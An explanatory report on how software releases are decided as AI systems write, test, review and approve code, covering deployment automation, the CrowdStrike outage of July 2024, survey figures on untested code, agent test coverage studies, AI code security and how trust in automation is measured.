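# Trust in AI for software release decisions, and how the software is tested

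## How a software release is decided and where AI enters

A software release puts a new version of a program, or a single change to it, into production, the live system that users and customers depend on. The release decision is whether to release a version, hold it back, or withdraw it afterwards. Developers and their managers have traditionally made this decision with help from automated checks. AI systems now write a growing share of the code considered for release, and companies also use them to test, review and in some cases approve that code. Most organisations surveyed on the subject report shipping code they have not fully tested, so it matters what pre-release checks catch and miss.

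### The path of one change

Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates discounts. The change usually goes through automated tests first, which are short programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. People decide which tests to write, and if nobody wrote one for an order with two discount codes, a mistake there goes unnoticed. Where the tests run also matters. Engineers at Instagram once ran them only on their own machines, so reviewers had to take the author's word that the tests had passed. After the company automated its releases, a change that broke the tests could hold up every later change until the engineer on duty noticed and removed it.

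The developer then submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that somebody checks before it joins the shared code. (Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls it a diff.) In code review, another developer reads the change, looks for mistakes and better designs, and accepts it or sends it back. Reviewers increasingly lack the time to do this. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer grew by 51% in a year. They attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps and can act on other systems. The changes also roughly doubled in size, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

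Once the reviewer accepts the change, the developer merges it into the shared code, often on condition that the tests still pass. Other teams reuse this code, so the change can break programs the developer has never heard of. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Meta's deployment tool of the same name, reports that known bugs in reused code affected about 14% of the program versions due to go into production. The tool holds such versions back automatically.

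After the merge, a change must pass one or more checks, called release gates, before it reaches production. A gate may be a rule about tests, a manager's signature, a risk score or a date. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, freezes deployments during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that a freeze stops every change, although only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents. Holding back good changes can also do harm. Grubic and colleagues recall a widely publicised site outage in 2014. Engineers had found the cause two months earlier and the fix was already in the shared code, but no deployment took place in those two months.

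Careful teams first give a new version to a small share of servers or users, which engineers call a canary. Conveyor, for example, updates a service in phases. After each phase it waits for a set period, compares error rates, response times and user activity with their earlier values, and continues only if they look normal. The owner of the service writes the rules for that judgement, and those rules could also miss the discount mistake. A shop that charges the wrong price returns no error messages, and its servers look healthy unless somebody monitors the average order value.

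If the measurements get worse, the tool or an engineer on duty rolls the change back by restoring the previous version. This limits the damage but doesn't undo it, because by then the shop has charged some customers the wrong amount.

### Automated release before language models

Companies automated parts of this process long before language models could read code. *50 Deployments A Day and The Perpetual Beta* (2009), a post on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, quotes an account of the system at IMVU, an online chat company. Every change triggered the full set of tests and went live if they passed, a practice engineers call continuous deployment. The tests took nine minutes and the deployment another six, and because the two steps overlapped, IMVU could release about six times an hour.

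*Continuous Deployment to Millions of Users 40 Times a Day* (Gorven, 2016) describes how Instagram moved the release decision from engineers to software in stages. At first an engineer installed a new version on one machine, read the logs and then released it to the rest. Next, a script installed the version, showed engineers the logs and prompted them to continue or stop. The script was later extended to compare error rates with fixed limits (server errors below 0.5% of requests, for instance), but it only gave a warning when a version exceeded them. The engineers then wrote rules for the two remaining choices, which were what changes to release and whether a release had succeeded. By then a person only had to answer "yes" a couple of times during a normal release, so the engineers automated those answers. For a while they turned the automation on only when they were at their desks to supervise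 it. Later they stopped supervising, and the service released 30 to 50 times a day, mostly with no human involvement. The paper lists a way to stop the automation and a fast rollback among the system's principles.

Fixed limits are a crude way to tell whether a new version is worse than the old one under real traffic. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a service Google built to compare the two versions directly. The service takes measurements from machines running the new version and from a control group running the old one, applies statistical tests to each pair of measurements, and returns PASS or FAIL. Google designed it to give no confidence score because the tool that carries out the release needs an answer it can act on. The service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

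The service has weaknesses that are relevant to any automated release check. It compares a new version with the old one, so a new version can pass by being no worse than a bad old one. It also learns from past releases what is normal for each program, so an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually cause it to classify the danger as normal. Davidovič and Beyer also report incidents in which engineers ignored a FAIL and pushed a broken release, and they attribute many of these to mistrust of complex automation.

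Kayenta, an open-source tool from Google and Netflix, can let a person decide doubtful cases. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe sending perhaps 1% of traffic to the new version and comparing it with a freshly started copy of the old one, so that start-up effects don't distort the result. The tool then scores the new version from 0 to 100. A successful score continues the release, a failing score reverses it, and a marginal score can go to a person for approval.

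By 2023, Meta normally released software without a human decision. Grubic and colleagues found that 97% of deployment pipelines for its services that run in containers, a standard way of packaging software, were fully automated. About 55% released every change as soon as it passed the tests, and the other 42% followed a schedule, mostly daily or weekly. In early 2018, only 12% of Meta's services had worked this way. About 5.4% of deployments failed, mostly in the early phases with little or no effect on production, and developers manually reversed or patched 0.92% of completed deployments. These figures come from the people who built the deployment tool, at a company with extensive monitoring, and a firm with weaker tests should not expect to match them.

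All these systems evaluated a new version by its test results or its behaviour once it was running, without reading the code. At Meta and many other companies, a colleague had normally read the code in review, so human judgement still entered the process at an earlier stage. Language models can take over that reading as well.

### Author, tester, reviewer, gatekeeper

An AI system can now take four roles in bringing a software change to production. The author writes the change, the tester designs and runs checks on it, the reviewer reads it and reports problems, and the gatekeeper decides whether it goes any further.

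Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, combines testing and review in its DevOps Agent. According to InfoQ's *AWS Expands DevOps Agent with AI-Powered Release Management to Validate Code* (2026), the agent checks each change against standards the customer writes in ordinary language and works out which other services the change could break. It then builds tests for that change and runs them in an environment that resembles production. Reviewers get the result along with logs and measurements that show how the program behaved during the tests.

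Meta uses AI in the other roles too. Its RACER tool writes routine changes, such as the removal of unused code, from prewritten prompts. Adams and colleagues put its output at about 3,000 merged changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions. A separate system, RADAR, selects changes that can go ahead without a human reviewer. For most AI-written changes it works in three layers:

- Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under US financial-reporting law.
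- A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in production.
- A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any layer goes to a person.

Giving several roles to one model saves time but can remove a safeguard. If a model writing software misunderstands how two discount codes should combine, it may well also write a test that checks for the wrong price, and the test will pass.

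### How much authority the AI has

An AI gatekeeper can have one of three levels of authority over a release. It can recommend while a person decides, decide unless a person objects in time, or decide alone.

AWS's agent recommends a verdict, but according to InfoQ a person still has to approve the release. The product's change log, *What's new*, lists the possible verdicts as BLOCK, Deploy with Caution, Standard Deployment, Request Permissions and Insufficient Data. Until AWS corrected its guide in September 2026, the guide listed a "Safe to Release" verdict, which the agent's report does not use. "Standard Deployment" is a weaker and arguably more honest assurance.

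When RADAR approves a change written by software, the change waits for a period that Meta can adjust, then merges into the shared code unless a human reviewer rejects it. This protects the code only if somebody reviews the change during that period. For changes written by people, RADAR can waive a colleague's review, but the author still chooses whether to ship. Merging a change doesn't in itself release it, but if a service automatically deploys every merged change that passes its tests, a change written by AI could reach users without any person taking an action.

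An AI decides alone when its approval takes effect immediately and nobody has a set opportunity to object. IMVU relied on a set of tests in the same way, and Instagram relied on tests and error limits. Some organisations now report releasing AI-approved changes without human approval.

A company decides how much authority to give an AI, and it can use the same model at any level of authority. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a language model that answers with a single 0 or 1 whether a change could cause an outage. The relative weight the model gives to the two answers becomes a risk score, which a company can use to trigger a warning, an additional review or a block. An AI that can only block changes may delay good ones, including security fixes. If it can release changes, it may send a faulty one to every user.

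Meta adjusted its own threshold in this way, from the 25% of changes with the lowest risk scores to the lowest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. But RADAR picks changes that look harmless, so low rates would be expected even if its review added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

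### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The best-known failure of an automated release check occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows machines. The failure did not involve AI judgement. The update was for CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that runs in the core of Windows to watch for attacks. A fault there can crash the whole machine. Microsoft, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

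CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February of that year, when a new version of the sensor introduced a new type of detection rule. The type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch, partly because every rule in the tests and in the first live updates had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. The new type passed a stress test in March, and four rules that used it went into production in March and April without trouble.

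At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules without a staged rollout. One of them required a specific value for the 21st input. A program called the Content Validator had passed both rules on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. Sensors that received the update tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed.

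No language model was involved in any of this. The faulty content consisted of pattern-matching rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the AI models in its sensor, and the validator checked files against a written definition. But the company relied on the validator much as others might rely on an AI to approve releases. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three grounds for the release: the tests in March, the earlier successful updates, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". None of these had tested the 21st input with a real value. An AI reviewer with access to the sensor's code might have spotted the mismatch, or it might have accepted the definition as the validator did.

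CrowdStrike has since corrected the validator and added tests for every new rule. It also sends updates to a small group of machines first and lets customers choose when to receive them. A staged rollout could have confined the crashes to the first group, though it would not have revealed the mismatch before the release.

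## What counts as untested code and how often it is shipped

CrowdStrike had tested its new type of detection rule before the crash of July 2024, but never with a real value in the 21st input. If asked whether the company had shipped untested code, an employee could fairly have answered either yes or no. Survey firms have asked thousands of people similar questions, and the results depend on how those people understood "untested".

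### Why no program is ever fully tested

A complete test of a program would run it on every input it could receive, but even tiny programs accept too many inputs for that. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers can receive 2⁶⁴ pairs, about 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to check them all. If the online shop has 30 discount codes and lets customers combine them freely, there are just over a billion combinations of codes, even if the goods, currency and date stay the same. The result can also depend on things other than the input, such as whether two customers claim the last discount at the same moment.

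Engineers can sometimes prove, without running a program, that it matches its written specification for every input. But the specification can be wrong, as the one behind CrowdStrike's validator was.

Testers therefore choose a small number of inputs: typical cases, cases at the edge of a rule (an order of exactly £50, if the discount starts at £50) and cases that have gone wrong before. Kevin Thompson, chief executive of the software-testing vendor Tricentis, gives the same advice in the company's *2026 Quality Transformation Report*: "You don't need to test everything—just test what matters."

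If "untested code" means any code that has not been fully tested, every company ships it. A more useful definition is a change that went live without the tests its owners think it needs, though owners differ on which tests are necessary.

### Four meanings of "untested"

Somebody who admits to shipping untested code may mean any of these:

- **No tests.** Nobody wrote a test for the new code, and no existing test happens to run it.
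- **Skipped tests.** The tests exist, but the team left some out, perhaps because the full set takes hours and the deadline was that evening.
- **Low coverage.** The team ran its tests, but they exercise only a small part of the code.
- **No security scan.** The tests show that the code works for ordinary users, and nobody checked what an attacker could do with it.

Coverage is the easiest of these to measure. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of production code that the tests exercise. For a single change, researchers often use diff coverage, which is the share of added executable lines that the tests run. If a developer adds 40 executable lines and the tests run 30 of them, diff coverage is 75%.

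A high coverage figure doesn't show that the code is right, because a test can run all 40 lines without checking the result. The part of a test that determines whether it passes, for instance by comparing the calculated price with £72, is called an oracle. A test without one can detect little more than a crash. Even with an oracle, a test that uses one order with one discount code may run every line and still miss a mistake that appears only when a customer enters two codes.

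### The two Tricentis surveys

Journalists most often quote figures from two surveys that Tricentis commissioned. The company published the results of the first in a press release, *Two-Thirds of Global Organizations Significantly at Risk of Software Outage* (2025), and those of the second in a June 2026 release and the full report. The survey firm Censuswide worked on both. Tricentis' *2025 Quality Transformation Report* (2025) confirms the firm's role in the first.

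| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Conducted | March 2025 | April 2026 |
| Respondents | 2,750 | 2,501 |
| Countries | 10 | 6: US, UK, Ireland, Germany, Japan, Singapore |
| Who answered | Technology executives, quality and operations leaders, IT practitioners, developers | Senior IT decision-makers, investors, quality and operations staff, all at organisations with 150 or more employees |
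| Result | 63% "ship code changes without fully testing them" | 60% "regularly ship untested code into production" |
| Main reasons given | Faster release cycles (46%), accidental slips (40%) | Leadership pressure (32%), too much code to test (30%) |

The two results use different words. A team that ran 900 of its 1,000 tests has shipped a change without fully testing it, but few people would call that change untested. The descriptions of the 2026 figure also differ. According to the report, 60% of organisations ship untested code "regularly", while the press release, Tricentis (2026), describes six in ten as "deploying untested code" and doesn't give a frequency. An organisation that did so once in a crisis would fit the release's description but not the report's. Neither text includes the question that was asked.

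For these reasons, the fall from 63% to 60% is poor evidence of improvement. The number of countries also fell from ten to six, and the figure varies between countries by far more than three points. In 2026 it was 68% in Germany, 66% in Ireland and Japan, 60% in the US and Singapore, and 49% in the UK. A change in each country's share of respondents could explain the whole drop.

Tricentis also breaks the 2026 result down by industry. The figure was highest in financial services (64%), retail (63%) and energy and utilities (58%), and it was above half in every major industry surveyed. The report says financial services "shipped the most untested code", but the survey counted the people who answered "yes", not the amount of untested code. A "yes" from a bank that skipped one minor test would count the same as a "yes" from a retailer that ran no tests.

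The percentages are shares of respondents, although Tricentis presents them as shares of organisations. Respondents varied widely in how closely they worked with testing. In the same survey, 93% of top executives believed their testing addressed the most critical risks, compared with 70% of the quality and operations staff responsible for it. Tricentis does not give this breakdown for untested code, but if executives are equally optimistic there, a sample with more testers would have produced a figure higher than 60%. How far the results can be generalised also depends on how Censuswide finds its respondents and what Tricentis, as a seller of testing tools, gains from such results.

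Neither figure is limited to code written by AI. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* implies that restriction in its headline and attributes the 60% to the accelerating use of AI. The survey can't support that attribution, because the share was about the same a year earlier, and Tricentis says AI adoption widened in between. Where the 2026 report separates the two kinds of code, 21% of organisations lacked confidence that they could deliver high-quality AI-generated code on deadline, compared with 33% for other code, which is contrary to what the headline would suggest.

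### Accident or choice

In its release on the 2026 results, Tricentis says organisations now deploy untested code knowingly, whereas in 2025 they "largely attributed this to accidental quality slips (40%)".

The company's 2025 figures contradict the first half of that account. That year Tricentis listed the need for faster release cycles first, at 46%, and accidental slips second, at 40%; the 2026 release omits the 46%. ITPro's *Poor software testing risks software outages*, an article on the 2025 survey, likewise reports that nearly half of respondents felt pressure to shorten release cycles and four in ten cited accidental deployments. A team that cuts its testing to release sooner normally does so by choice, so choice already ranked above accident in 2025.

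The second half is harder to assess. Leadership pressure, which 32% gave as a reason in 2026, suggests that somebody chose speed over testing. "Too much code to test", which 30% gave, could describe a team that decided what to leave out or one that lost track. Tricentis gives no 2026 figure for accidental slips, so readers can't tell whether they became rarer, or even whether respondents could choose that answer. If the two years were comparable, the clearest change would be the fall in the share who blamed pressure for speed, from 46% to 32%.

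It is also unclear whether the 32% is a share of all respondents or only of those who ship untested code. If it is the second, about 19% of all respondents blamed their leaders. ITPro wrote that 32% of organisations "admit that they are doing it knowingly", which treats the share who gave one reason for shipping untested code as the total who do it on purpose.

Only the press release links the 30% figure to AI. The report describes the reason as "having too much code to test", while the release describes it as "the sheer volume of AI-generated code". At most one of these wordings can match the answer that respondents picked. The difference matters because a team can have too much code to test even if AI wrote none of it, and this answer is the survey's only direct link between AI and untested code.

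### Surveys about AI-written code

Some 2026 surveys ask specifically about AI-written code, though not always about testing it. *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026), by Sauce Labs, which sells testing tools, surveyed 400 executives and engineering leaders in the US and found that 83% of organisations run production code that is more than 10% AI-generated. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article published in November, reports on a study which concluded that verification "has not kept pace with that shift". Neither Sauce Labs' 83% nor TechRadar's "nearly all" is a rate of untested code, because both could include teams that test every AI-written line.

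TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) is closer to the subject, but it measures understanding, which is also different from testing. A developer who can't follow a sorting routine can still test it well by checking whether the list is in order, and may ship a three-line change they fully understand without testing it. The wording also covers any team that has merged such code even once. TestMu AI, formerly LambdaTest, is another seller of testing tools.

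### How often AI agents include tests

Evidence from code repositories doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Most of the research on agents and tests uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five AI coding agents made on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their accounts, labels on their pull requests and the authorship details stored with each change. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, a rough sign of popularity. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of that subset, so its averages for "AI agents" mostly describe Codex in mid-2025.

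*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of requests in the subset that added or modified at least one test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of that rise came from Codex, which first appears in the data in May and went from 31% to 58% by July. Devin, the only agent with requests in January, had reached 34% by July, and Cursor was at 23%.

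Some changes need no test, so a request without a test file is not always a lapse. Haque and colleagues found that agents included test files in 1% to 13% of documentation changes, depending on the agent, but in 30% to 58% of new features. They identified test files by name and location, and warn that having a test file doesn't mean the tests are good or sufficient.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, narrowed the count to changes that are more likely to need a test. They took AIDev requests in Java and Python and discarded those that changed only comments. Of the 4,387 remaining requests that changed code other than tests, 49.6% also changed tests. Project maintainers didn't seem to insist on tests. By the paper's counts, they merged 77% of the requests without test changes and 62% of those with them. The requests without test changes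 may have been smaller and simpler, which would explain at least part of the gap.

These rates are similar to those for people working without agents. Milanese and colleagues examined the 114,134 pull requests that developers merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. About 18,400 showed signs of an AI agent's involvement. Test code changed in 60.1% of those and 59.4% of the rest. An earlier study by the same group, which used the AIDev dataset and covered four programming languages, found rates of 42.9% with agents and 40.0% without.

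Agents and people change test code in nearly the same share of requests overall, but the shares differ within projects. When Milanese and colleagues compared requests of equal size within the same repository, the odds that a request changed test code were 1.65 times higher if an agent was involved. In a project where people change tests in half of their requests, that would put agents at about 62%. Agents seem to do more of their work in projects that test less, which lowers their overall average. Agents also add tests more often, while people more often modify or delete existing ones.

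The study's human group may include people who used AI without leaving a trace, and the median repository had only three stars, so the results may not hold for a large company's code. But shipping changes without new tests is an old habit. Milanese and colleagues cite research from 2017 on 61 open-source Java projects. In half of them, fewer than a quarter of the bug fixes touched any test.

### What the existing tests catch

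A code change without new tests may still be well tested, because the project's existing tests can run the new lines. To find out how often they do, Dipongkor and colleagues ran full test suites on merged pull requests from AI agents, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. They first removed any changes the agents had made to tests.

Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. About a third of the Java requests were fully covered, while in 64.8% of the Python requests existing tests ran none of the changed lines. These figures are probably the closest to a direct measurement of untested code in the strictest sense, although they exclude any tests the agents added. They cover open-source projects that the researchers could build and run, and some tests may not work properly outside a project's own setup, which would make coverage look lower than it is.

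### When the only tests come from the author

Code whose only tests come from the agent that wrote it is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the shop has discount codes for 10% and 20% off, and wants the second discount to apply to the already reduced price, so that a £100 order costs £72. The agent writes code that adds the percentages and charges £70, then writes a test that checks for £70. The test passes, covers every line and has an oracle, so the change would count as tested in every study described so far, even though nobody has compared the code with what the shop wanted.

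The test shows that the code runs without crashing, and it will fail if a later change alters the price by accident. It can't reveal that the agent misunderstood the rule, because the agent wrote the same misunderstanding into the test. A person who tests their own code can make the same error. A check for that error has to come from somewhere else, such as an older test, a written requirement that gives the right price, or a colleague who knows how the discounts should combine. It seems fair to count such code as tested for crashes and later accidental changes, but not for its author's mistakes about the task.

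Agents' tests often fail to cover even the agent's own code. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the tests with and without the agents' contributions. With them, average coverage of the changed lines rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. Coverage improved in only 23 of 64 Java requests and 136 of 605 Python requests. In many of the other Java requests, existing tests already ran every changed line. But about three quarters of the Python requests that brought no gain contained new tests that ran none of the changed lines the older tests had missed, so a reviewer could not assume that new tests exercised the new code.

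The gaps were widest in error handling, the code that runs when something else has failed. Tests missed 81% of the error-handling lines that agents added in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. In the shop, such code might handle a payment service that stops responding halfway through an order. It seldom runs in ordinary use, so a fault in it can stay hidden until an outage.

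Agents may leave no more code untested than people do. In the 95 repositories that Milanese and colleagues could build, they detected no difference in how well the tests covered changes made with and without agents. The tests that agents added were also more likely to have an oracle. Among requests that contained only tests, those made with agents covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but that result comes from 11 repositories. Dipongkor and colleagues did not compare agents with people, so their figures show that agents leave code untested, but not that people would have left less.

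Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the program's new behaviour. This may be because an agent runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again until the tests pass. If the shop changes how two discounts combine and the old test uses only one discount, the test still passes and the agent has no failure to react to.

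### What a security scan would find

Ordinary tests check that a program works when people use it as intended, while security testers look for ways to make it do something it shouldn't. Suppose the code that applies discounts inserts whatever the customer types straight into a database query. A valid discount code gives the right price, and all the tests pass. But an attacker can type part of a database command instead and perhaps read other customers' orders. This flaw, known as injection, is in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications.

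Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, tested code from more than 100 AI models in four rounds over a year. The models received no instructions about security. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code compiled almost every time, meaning that a computer could turn it into a working program. On average, only 56% of the results passed the security test, compared with 55% at the start. In the other 44%, the model introduced a flaw from the OWASP list.

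Choosing a different model helped somewhat. In Veracode's summer 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best result, at 68%, while six of eleven models scored between 50% and 53% (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). Models designed to reason at length before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others. Neither larger models nor models specialised in coding had a meaningful advantage. These results don't cover models released since the summer.

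A company can pass all its own tests and truthfully deny shipping untested code, even though nobody has looked for flaws of this kind. Veracode's 44% describes code that models wrote for its own test tasks, before any team had reviewed, scanned or released it. The figure is better read as a rough estimate of how often a scan would find a flaw if a team gave a model a similar task, didn't mention security and accepted the first answer. It is not the share of live software with such a flaw, though Constantin writes that AI "still ships a security hole in nearly half of it". How many of these flaws reach users depends on how often real changes involve similar risks and on what each team catches before release.

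## What trust in an AI's judgement means and how it is measured

The problems a team catches before release depend partly on how it responds to its tools' judgements. When an AI judges that a change is ready, people can act on that judgement, check it first or ignore it. Surveys tend to use the word "trust" for all of this, although people's trust in a tool doesn't always match how much they use it.

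### Trust as an attitude

Much of the research on trust in machines predates language models and deals with autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and their trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it, but circumstances can prevent them from doing so. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

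Four terms follow from this for release decisions:

- Stated trust is what people say about their confidence in an AI's judgement.
- Reliance is acting on that judgement in a particular case, for example by releasing a change because the AI approved it.
- Delegation is a standing arrangement under which the AI's judgement takes effect without a person approving it.
- Calibrated trust is trust that is high where the AI is usually right and low where it is often wrong.

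### How trust and reliance come apart

Suppose the online shop has an AI that recommends which changes to release, and the developers think it misses pricing mistakes. On the evening before a sale, twelve changes are waiting and nobody has time to read them, so the team releases the nine that the AI approved. The team's reliance on the AI is high even though its stated trust is low. Developers at a bank might think highly of the same AI but never use it, because the bank forbids them to send code to an outside supplier.

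Experiments summarised in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. Regular use doesn't necessarily build trust. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes a study of 106 professional developers who came to see AI tools as more useful and enjoyable after using them regularly, but no more trustworthy.

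People can trust an AI and still check its work. In the survey behind *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 44.5% of respondents mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code, while 89.8% said they always or often verified it. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them both trusted the code and regularly verified it.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes a philosophical view that trust excludes monitoring, because nobody can betray a person who is watching them. Other philosophers doubt that anyone can trust an AI, since it has no capacity to betray. Researchers most often use the definition from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that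 party. These disagreements affect how to read a survey, because one respondent who reports trusting an AI may mean that they would leave it unsupervised, and another that they find it helpful as long as they check everything.

Delegation makes the attitudes of individual developers less important. If the shop's managers let the AI release changes by itself, their choice applies to every later change, including those of a new engineer who thinks the AI is unreliable. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that delegation also changes the evidence a company needs, even for the same code. Their example is a patch that repairs a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an AI agent adds it without review, the company also needs to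 know how much damage a mistake could do, how soon somebody would notice, and whether the agent behaves consistently, because it will make the next decision unsupervised too. They have not yet tested this conceptual argument on real teams.

A developer may also rely on an AI because they trust the tests and reviews around it. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering" when stronger trust in those checks replaces weak trust in the AI's output. For example, a developer might release code they have doubts about because they are sure the tests would have caught a mistake. That is reasonable if the tests are independent of the AI, but if the AI also wrote the tests, relying on them means trusting the AI.

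### When trust is well placed

Trusting automation too much or too little can do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits. Like the mill operators, the Google engineers who ignored a FAIL from the company's canary service trusted automation too little, but the result was worse because they released a broken version.

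Trust can match an AI's average accuracy and still be of little help in deciding what to check. Say the shop's AI is right about 90% of changes, and the developers know this. It might be right about 99% of changes to product descriptions but only 60% of changes to discounts. Developers who are 90% confident in every recommendation will check the descriptions too carefully and the discounts too little. Lee and See use the term specificity for the ability to distinguish between an AI's functions in this way. Specificity also applies over time, so trust should change if an update makes the AI better or worse. Resolution is their term for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent tool only slightly more than a mediocre one.

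Philosophers, as Baltes and colleagues explain, separate justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party can do. Before the outage of July 2024, CrowdStrike trusted its Content Validator based on tests and updates that had never used a real value in the 21st input. That trust was arguably justified to some extent, but it was not well grounded. If a company picks an AI at random and happens to get a reliable one, its trust is well grounded but not justified, and its release records would not show the problem.

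### Survey questions and trust scales

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask one question, as Tricentis did about AI and release decisions. A single question can reach thousands of people, but their answers depend on which task and which AI they have in mind, and on what they think would happen after a mistake. The answers also can't show whether the AI deserves that trust.

Questions that ask for a comparison are somewhat easier to interpret. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, put matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests to 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Initial trust in the AI-written requests was rated lower by 64.9% of them. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written request, and 19.4% would block a human-written one. Rahman and colleagues say they do not regard individual questions of this kind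 as validated measures of trust.

The order and wording of survey questions can create part of the difference between ratings of AI-written and human-written changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second, and it specifically mentioned additional explanation from a human. The paper therefore treats the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

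Trust scales combine several questions so that an odd answer to one of them matters less. The best known asks people how far they agree with 12 statements about an automated system, such as "I am confident in the system". Jian, Bisantz and colleagues describe how they built it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Most researchers cite the journal version, published two years later. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped choose 96 words connected with trust and distrust, and another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Words that scored high for trust almost always scored low for distrust (a correlation of about −0.95), so the researchers treated the two as opposites. Finally, participants judged how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers used statistics to group the words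 into the scale's 12 topics.

This procedure was more systematic than earlier ones, in which researchers wrote questions to fit their own theories. But the participants rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. Expert reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) found no account of how the words became statements, and could not tell whether anybody had tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A high score for one AI is therefore weak evidence of high trust, although comparing the scores of two AIs may still be informative.

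A questionnaire cannot show what people do when they have something to lose. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, under one condition, participants who scored high for complacency about automation detected more of its failures than those who scored low (53.4% compared with 18.7%).

### Acceptance and override rates

Companies that make AI tools can record what developers do with each suggestion. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that people follow, and the override rate is the share that they reject. Both are easy to collect and don't rely on self-reports.

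Baltes and colleagues wrote their review largely in response to researchers who treated the acceptance rate as a measure of trust. They note that employees of companies with an interest in selling AI tools, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, co-wrote some of this work. To see how software researchers use the word "trust", they searched 2,670 papers that five leading conferences and journals published between 2022 and 2024, and found it in the title or abstract of 58. Only three of the 58 defined it, and only one used an established model of trust. In the related field of information systems, 20 of the 24 papers they examined built on such a model. The gap is wide, although the two samples are not strictly comparable and a search for one word misses papers that study the same thing under another name.

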